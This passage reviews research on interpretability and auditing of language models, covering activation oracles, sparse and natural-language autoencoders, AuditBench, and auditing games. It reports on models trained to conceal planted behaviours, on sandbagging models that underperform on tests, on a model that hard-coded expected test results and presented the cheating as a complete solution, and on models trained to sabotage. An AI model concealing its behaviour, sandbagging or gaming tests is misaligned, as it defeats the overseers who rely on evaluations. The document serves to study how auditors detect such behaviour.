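An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers have trained further to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how it works. The investigator runs the original model on some text and records its activations at chosen tokens, which are words or parts of words. The investigator then writes a prompt that contains a placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling it to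 the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

The oracle then writes an answer in the usual way. It was trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the recorded activations.

The oracles could reveal some things that a model had learned to hide. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. However, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles are hard to evaluate because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, which doesn't help an investigator who already has the text.

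A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that it consists of two modified copies of the model. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, on the assumption that a text must be informative if it allows an accurate reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual measure of success, the share of variance explained:

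1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0.

This measures the text as a whole, so a description can score well and still contain false details. In one example from Anthropic, the description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) suggests that one reason may be the describing model's expectations about what text is plausible. How training starts may also matter. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. It also warns that the tool takes a lot of compute, since it writes hundreds of tokens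 for every activation it reads.

### Whether the tools helped to predict behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues turned the results of CHIVE's edits into claims. Each claim states that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. This was the transcript-only baseline. In the other conditions, the predictor could also use one of the tools up to five times:

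| Tool | What the predictor chose | What the tool returned |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Part of the conversation and a question | An answer |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Up to 32 tokens | A description of the activation at each token |
| Sparse autoencoder | Up to 32 tokens | Labels for the 15 most active features at each token |

The main test used 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The team had removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not reproduce. They measured the AUROC, another name for the AUC, which here is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. They repeated the test with two other predictors:

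| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini markedly worse. The team also varied the number of tool calls and tokens per call for Opus. AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. With this many claims, the standard error of a single AUROC near 0.81 is about 0.012. The difference between two conditions should be more precise than if their scores were independent, because both use the same claims. An improvement of more than about 0.03 is therefore unlikely.

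The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. The team also had another model, Claude Fable 5, work overnight to improve each tool's instructions and settings, without success. All four researchers had worked on *Activation Oracles*, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

### Why the tools did not help

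The predictor used what the tools returned. The natural-language autoencoder's output changed the predictor's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the loss and the gain roughly cancelled out.

Descriptions of Gemma's activations improved some predictions and worsened others. In one case, Gemma explained a fragment of code, "*&a5", as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, when it was an artefact of the program that had produced the code. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would make the same mistake if given the fragment alone. The descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation throughout, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did repeat the mistake.

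In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals but had no channel name, so it copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor lowered from 0.56 to 0.32 its probability that changing the default would matter. But changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%) had a description stating that one caused the other. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction improved the AUROC by just 0.001, so the conversation already contained nearly all the useful information in them.

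Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tool do better on planted behaviours, such as those in the AuditBench collection. If a model has learned to conceal the word "moon", its activations may noticeably represent the moon during a conversation that never mentions it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so its presence in the activations is unsurprising. The activations may also not reveal the causal link, and finding it might require examining the network's parameters. Or the activations may contain the link, and better tools could find it.

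The predictor in this test had read-only access, so it could not edit the prompt or change the activations to see what happened. Doing so would have amounted to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. This restriction excluded some widely used interpretability methods. It also leaves the highest achievable score unknown, since some results may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

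The behaviours were also ones that prompt edits can explain, and a developer who can run the edit does not need a prediction. Interpretability tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists, for example in determining whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the easier cases is a bad sign for the harder ones. This argument by analogy seems reasonable, but it may not hold, because a suspicion that the model never mentions might be detectable in its activations, much as a hidden word is.

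A separate experiment tested whether a model has useful access to its own workings. The team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

### Whether the causes could have been guessed

Some researchers value interpretability tools mainly as a source of hypotheses, which they can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led to an explanation. They described each behaviour to two older models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses, ten times per model. Both models' training data ended before the cases appeared in print. A judge model decided which guess, if any, matched the published cause. The table shows how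 many of the ten attempts included it among the first three guesses:

| Behaviour | Published cause | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered an English prompt in Russian | Training prompts translated into English, with the answers left in the original language | 10 | 6 |
| Ignored a calculator's wrong result | Had already worked out the answer itself | 10 | 10 |
| Completed a rhyming couplet | Had chosen a rhyme before starting the line | 8 | 10 |
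| Kept repeating a wrong answer | Had memorised it from a wrongly labelled training example | 10 | 10 |

A developer could therefore have reached all four hypotheses without reading any activations. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only four cases, and the people who described them already knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included. When one of three guesses is correct, the developer still has to work out which one. Reading activations might help with that, although there was no sign of this in the main test. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools could be useful for other tasks, such as scanning large numbers of conversations for anything unusual.

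### Comparing two models' outputs

Model diffing is the search for differences between two models' outputs. Developers can use it to learn how a model has changed, for instance after an update. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods for this, using both models' responses to 1,000 WildChat prompts.

In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, the software clusters these differences, and the language model summarises each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". The alternative passes all the responses through a third model, called the reader, and uses the reader's sparse autoencoder to find the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of responses. It then turns those features into hypotheses. Both methods are black-box, because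 the sparse autoencoder is applied to the reader's activations and not to those of the models being compared.

Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 fresh prompts, with a judge deciding which response, if either, showed the behaviour more strongly. They calculated

frequency = pairs in which the behaviour appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the predicted model shows it more / pairs in which it appears.

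Earlier work had combined these into one number, the difference between how often the two models show the behaviour. But a behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs, always in the predicted model, has a difference of 10 points, and so does one that appears in every pair but in the predicted model only 55% of the time.

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three comparisons. The sparse autoencoder tended to pick out details, such as more use of the characters that form a table, while the language model described the behaviour more generally. Both methods found that one model had learned to give risky financial advice, but only the language model detected that this model's responses had also become much shorter (68 tokens on average instead of 496). In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer one used more tables. A direct count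 confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the newer version's responses, up from 0.7%.

Both methods missed the assumption planted in one model, that its user was a woman. The model never stated this explicitly in its responses, and few of the prompts gave it a chance to. A method that reads only outputs cannot find a behaviour that doesn't appear in them, but Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed this one. Activation oracles outperformed earlier interpretability tools on models with a similar hidden assumption, but in those tests the investigators knew what to ask about.

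Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtract the original model's activations from those of the changed model and have a natural-language autoencoder describe the difference. This recovered the hidden word from most of the models that had learned to conceal one. Because these secrets were planted, the result fits the pattern Karvonen and colleagues describe and does not show that the method would explain an ordinary update.

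### Using a sparse autoencoder to search text

The strongest case for sparse autoencoders here is for labelling large amounts of text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) pass each document through a reader model and record the highest activation of each of about 61,000 labelled features. The developer can reuse these scores for new comparisons, while a language model has to reread the text each time. In their own tests of model diffing, sparse autoencoders found larger differences than a language model at between a half and an eighth of the cost. Kempf and colleagues got different results partly because they used an improved language-model method and different measures.

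The scores can also reveal unexpected correlations. For each pair of features, Jiang and colleagues calculate the normalised pointwise mutual information,

ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −ln p(i, j),

where p(i) is the share of documents containing feature i and p(i, j) is the share containing both. The result is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 documents are in Croatian, 10 contain many emojis and 4 have both properties. The features then occur together 80 times as often as they would by chance, and the score is 0.79. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the method keeps only features whose labels have different meanings.

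Jiang and colleagues tested this by adding ten documents with planted correlations, including Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 others. The sparse autoencoder recovered the correlations. A language model that read all 1,000 documents found them only when the documents were in certain orders. The test is small, but a tool that checks every pair of features is well suited to finding rare combinations in a large collection. A person still has to read the documents behind each pair, since there are many pairs and some labels are wrong.

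The same approach can find spurious correlations in training data before they cause errors. Jiang and colleagues applied it to the data used to train Tulu 3, an open language model, and found that mathematics problems in a particular format often appeared with the phrase "I hope it is correct". When they gave the trained model problems in that format, it used the phrase in its answers.

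## Auditing language models for planted behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of the ways an ordinary language model misbehaves, so when an investigator finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the model is sound or the investigation was poor. Researchers avoid this problem with auditing games. One team trains a behaviour into a model and usually also trains the model not to reveal it. Investigators who don't know the behaviour then examine the model and submit their conclusions, which the organisers compare with the planted behaviour. By repeating the game with and without a tool, the organisers can measure the tool's uplift, meaning how much it improves the investigators' results. Researchers often call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

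The approach resembles planting trojans in image classifiers, except that the investigators have to describe the behaviour themselves instead of choosing from a list.

### A game with four teams

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which teams looked for an objective planted in a language model. The objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered it. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques used in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

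Some of the same researchers later replaced the human teams with automated agents, which can play the same game many times. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data were key to winning. The search makes the result harder to interpret, because if the training data contain documents about the planted objective, a search may reveal it without anyone studying the model's activations. Outside auditors seldom have the training data, and there may be no documents describing a behaviour that nobody planted.

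A single model is also too little to compare tools on, since a tool may suit one behaviour and not another.

### The 56 models in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, appear only when a particular topic comes up.

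The team planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to train the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train it on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which it had shown the behaviour. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them to conceal it. The milder form trained the model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stricter form also penalised answers that did. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and two forms of concealment training gave 56 models.

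The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess described the planted behaviour. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 for each model under investigation.

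| Tools available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Three black-box prompting tools, used by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

The scoring is lenient because the investigator has ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. Every model in the collection has a planted behaviour, so the scoring also doesn't test for false alarms on models without one.

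### How much the white-box tools helped

The five white-box tools included the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle. A third, the logit lens, converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would produce if they were the final activations. The other two used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it writes. One direction was meant to make the model more honest, and the other to make it reveal its behaviour.

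On average, these tools helped with only one of the four classes of model:

| Behaviour planted with | Training to conceal it | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | About 34% with and without them |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Stricter | 3.8 points worse |

The four classes are the same size, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Honesty steering accounts for much of the loss. The other four tools have an average gain of about 3 percentage points across all 56 models, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference (about 1.8 points), even if every run is treated as independent. The activation oracle and the steering meant to reveal the behaviour were the best of the five, and each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The sparse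 autoencoder and the logit lens helped little in any class.

The success of the black-box tools also depended on how the model was trained. The best one succeeded in 87% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training and in 83% with the stricter training. On demonstration-trained models with the stricter training, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none did better by more than 2.1 points.

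Sheshadri and colleagues describe one model for which the sparse autoencoder clearly helped. The model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. The agent succeeded more often still with the activation oracle (14 runs) and with two of the black-box tools that use a helper model (15 runs each).

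A difference as large as 1 against 8 would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time, but the benchmark has 56 such comparisons for each tool, and the team chose this one as an illustration. The model was also one of the 12 they had used to develop the tools. All 12 had the milder concealment training, which may be one reason the white-box tools did better on models with that training.

One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped uncover this behaviour, but a black-box tool with a helper model revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on demonstrations.

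### Why good evidence went unused

A tool can produce relevant evidence without improving the investigation, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool at all, as in two thirds of the runs where one of the black-box tools was available. When a helper model automatically applied that tool's technique to many prompts, the success rate rose from about 35% to 58%.

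Some tools distracted the agent from more productive work. Honesty steering often made a model admit to faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated. The summaries from Petri had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. The summaries raised the number of successful identifications from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs for a model that agreed with users even when they were wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for a model that withheld information to protect animals.

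In other cases the agent saw the evidence but did not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results and presenting this as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder returned features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent took this for sycophancy.

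These failures partly reflect the investigator's limits. A person or a stronger model might make better use of the same features, so the benchmark measures how well a tool works for a particular agent, not everything its output could reveal.

### Traces left by narrow training

A more basic objection is that planting a behaviour may leave signs that would not accompany a natural one. Most researchers plant behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, in which they take a finished model and train it further on data about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 models made in this way. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. For each of the first five positions j in a passage, they calculated the average difference

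δⱼ = mean(activation after fine-tuning − activation before fine-tuning).

They then turned the difference δⱼ into text, either by finding the words the model associates with it or by adding it to the model's activations while the model generated text. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the first method produced words such as "culinary". With the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista with text about a cake-baking method.

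An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results could send 50 prompts and identified the aim for 39%. The standard for success was low, since recognising the subject of the false facts was enough. Under a stricter standard that required specific details, the success rates were 30% and 1%.

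The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. All the training texts shared a theme, so the model could improve its predictions by expecting that theme everywhere. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along δⱼ with the original model's values. All three models they examined became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting unrelated text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces. A developer who compares two versions of a model after a routine update should therefore not expect the method to work nearly as well.

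Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. When half the data was unrelated, their agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the planted beliefs. The mixing also weakened those beliefs, especially in one of the three models, and a weaker behaviour may be harder to find by any method.

### The model organism lottery

Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours in small models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods. To separate the method from the strength of the behaviour, they adjusted the training so that every version of a model showed its behaviour about equally often. Nearly all versions were within six percentage points of a single reference version.

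The white-box results still varied widely. The method that produced the most readable models depended on the behaviour, the interpretability tool and the original model. Retraining the baking models with the data in a different order changed the results little, so random variation in training does not explain the differences.

The most realistic method altered part of the data used in the model's original training instead of adding another round of training at the end. Models trained this way were usually among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. Models that had learned a behaviour only by imitating another model's responses were often harder still. Activation oracles revealed the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on these imitators, compared with 41.1% on directly trained models, possibly because the imitators never saw the unnatural, single-subject texts used to train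 the directly trained models.

Mixing in unrelated data had an inconsistent effect on the activation oracle's accuracy. In eight comparisons, it substantially lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. This differs from what Minder and colleagues found, although the two teams used different models and measures. The sparse autoencoders produced so little usable signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

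The way researchers plant a behaviour can also make it harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these small models and found that some of the training methods had damaged general abilities. The models that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens (a rank correlation of 0.76). One remedy they propose is to blend the weights of the two versions:

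new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights.

In one of their own models, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 did not change how common the planted behaviour was, and it moved the model's other abilities back towards those of the original model.

Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in models that answered medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An automated auditor investigated 163 models, and another model scored its conclusions from 1 to 5. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but steering lowered the average score by 0.21 for the bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients. The auditor's success without white-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias, and an auditor can read that reasoning without access to activations.

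These results weaken AuditBench's evidence for white-box tools, because the tools did best on models trained on documents about a single theme, and Minder and colleagues found clear traces in such models. The best black-box tool may have had a similar advantage, since a model trained on documents about its own behaviour can reproduce similar text. Neither kind of tool can be expected to do as well on behaviours that nobody planted, and the white-box tools did not improve predictions on natural behaviours in Gemma.

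### A game in which black-box methods failed

The strongest case against relying on black-box tools involves sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability on a test. A developer could then mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models, of which two had learned to underperform under certain conditions and three were benign. Some of the models, including two of the benign ones, also had odd but harmless habits meant to confuse the auditors.

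The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and classified only one of the five models correctly. They rated each of the three benign models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and judged one of the two sandbaggers to be the only model fit for release. One of the benign models was a copy of a small model they already trusted, with extra layers that did nothing. They rated it 95% likely to be sandbagging, partly because they expected a larger model to perform better.

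Linear probes trained to detect deception gave high scores to the sandbagger that the auditors missed. But the probes also responded to harmless habits in other models, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. Taylor and colleagues think that using the probes would have somewhat improved the predictions. They tried sparse autoencoders only after learning which models were sandbagging. These revealed some suspicious features, but it is unclear whether the auditors could have used them without raising more false alarms.

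In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training a model on one correctly solved example from a test often restored its hidden abilities, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. The method also improved some of the benign models. The auditors finished with two of the five classified correctly. They ran out of time before trying the method on every test, and later analysis showed it would probably have exposed the other sandbagger.

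The game had only one team of auditors and five models, so it cannot give a reliable success rate. The auditors also faced opponents who trained models specifically to defeat black-box methods. Auditors do better when a model does not conceal its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind game in which a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and flagged neither of the two benign models.

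### Auditing clinical prediction models

A language model can also audit a much simpler model, which makes each of the auditor's claims easier to check. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial. The models used 25 facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, to predict either death within six months or a combined outcome of death or dependency. They then made three flawed copies of each model, giving 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

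Each flaw changed the log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the predicted risk. There were three kinds:

- The model underestimated the risk for a subgroup by 1.0, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%.
- It reversed the effect of an established risk factor.
- Its predictions jumped by 1.0 at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which examined each model three times. It could run calculations and ask for the model's prediction for any patient it made up, but it could not see the model's internals or the flaw. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. Since the three runs on a model always agreed, the result amounts to success on 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%.

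A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws found all 24, also using only the predictions. The comparison favours the script, because they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model had no such list, but its instructions named the three kinds of flaw. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the model would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

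Neither the script nor the auditor used patients' actual outcomes. Error analysis on held-out patients should also reveal flaws this large, although Liu and Yang did not test this. Suppose about 455 of the 7,578 test patients with known outcomes (6%) belong to a subgroup whose true risk is 50%, and the model predicts 27% for them. The 23-point gap is about ten times the standard error of the observed risk. A search of the recorded attributes, like Slice Finder's, would easily detect this gap.

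The auditor raised many false alarms, reporting at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. A program could check 1,089 of the problems the auditor reported, and 655 (60%) failed. To pass, a subgroup or step needed an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Most of the failures were real effects that were too small to pass, typically steps of about 0.15 in models whose predictions naturally change in steps. Another 79 applied only to some patients, and the program could not find the remaining 164 (15% of all the checkable reports). Users therefore have to check each reported problem, although the planted flaw was listed first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

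The study's white-box condition was small. Liu and Yang gave the auditor the weights of the two clean neural networks and measured how closely the formula it wrote for each network reproduced the network's predictions. The share of variance explained (R²) was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. The weights therefore hardly improved the description, but the comparison doesn't test whether they help an auditor find planted flaws, because these networks had none.

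*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) made a fuller comparison, using networks trained on simulated patients. For one network, the training labels omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients. GPT-6 Astra identified the affected group in all three runs with access to the weights and all three with predictions only. On a network trained with correct labels, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none in three without them.

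The ability to run calculations made much more difference. When the weights were in the prompt and the auditor had no calculator, it could reliably describe networks with 353 weights, but not ones with 3,457. With a calculator, it correctly described the planted relationship in all 39 runs, even when the network had 38,401 weights. In 12 of these runs, it was given only the network's predictions.

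These clinical models are unusually well suited to black-box auditing because they have at most 25 inputs. An auditor can cover most of what the model does by varying each input in turn and then trying pairs. A language model has too many possible prompts to cover this way, so an auditor can run many queries and still miss a behaviour that depends on an unusual prompt.

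## Checking an interpretability claim before relying on it

When an auditor's queries cannot cover everything a model does, an explanation of its internals may be the best lead available, so it should be checked. A developer can test the interpretability tool by running it on an untrained network and by comparing its results with those of other tools. To test the claim itself, the developer can use it to predict the network's behaviour, or change the feature it names and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. The developer can also read the examples directly to see whether the tool was needed.

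### Control: a randomised network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared its saliency maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot explain anything the network learned. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

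Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the weights were randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked convincing because, like an edge detector, they outlined the bird in the photograph. Maps from Integrated Gradients still showed the bird after randomisation, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original map.

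Two replies limit what the test can show. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the result depends on the task. If a photograph contains one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps are to be expected. They joined photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one. They still agree that a method whose output does not depend on the model is useless for debugging.

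Bad maps can also pass the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise passes easily, because two unrelated noise maps look nothing alike. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that revealed the copyright tag on the horse photographs, did poorly on the test but outperformed several gradient methods when the team blurred the regions each map marked as important and measured the effect on the output. One reason for its poor result is that the early layers stay intact until the end of the randomisation, and a faithful map should still exclude whatever those layers ignore. Binder and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the horse study, advise against using the test to rank methods.

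A method's test result can also depend on the network and the data. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on a classifier for collapsed lungs. A method passed if randomising the whole network changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different X-ray did. Five methods failed, but Guided Backpropagation passed. Developers should therefore run the test on their own network instead of relying on published results, and treat a pass as a minimum requirement.

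Sparse autoencoders need the same control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They tested how well automatically written labels for each feature identified the words that activated it. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, probably because even a random network responds consistently to the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. A feature that responds to a single word is therefore weak evidence of anything the network learned. In the later layers of trained networks, however, features responded to a wider range of words.

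Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model, keeping some of its parts at or near their random starting values throughout training. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. These results show that high scores are not enough to validate an autoencoder. They do not prove that ordinary features are arbitrary, because in one version each feature's direction could still move by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

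*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends turning such controls into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found "activity" related to the people's emotions. If a developer repeats an analysis on B randomised networks and the real network's result is stronger than all of theirs, the p-value is

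1 / (B + 1).

Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

### Agreement: other methods and other runs

Data scientists often find that explanations of the same prediction conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 who used such tools at work, and 21 had often encountered disagreements. One described two explanations of a refused loan, in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to the other. The team's simplest measure compares the k most important features from each method:

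agreement = number of features on both lists / k.

If two lists of five features share two features, their agreement is 0.4. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for choosing between explanations, such as trusting a favourite method, or no way to choose.

When two interpretability methods disagree, either could be wrong, or both may be right about different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, while occlusion measures the effect of hiding a whole region. Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share a flaw, as two gradient methods might.

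The same method can also give different results when a model is retrained. When Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of collapsed-lung classifier twice, the similarity between the two sets of maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the method, where 1 means identical. Networks trained to outline the collapse scored 0.98. Two equally accurate classifiers may rely on different cues, so their maps could differ without being wrong, but a map from one is poor evidence about the other.

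To check a sparse autoencoder feature, a developer can train a few more autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points and see whether the feature reappears. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared between such runs on Llama 3 8B. Recurring features seem to matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Removing features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones.

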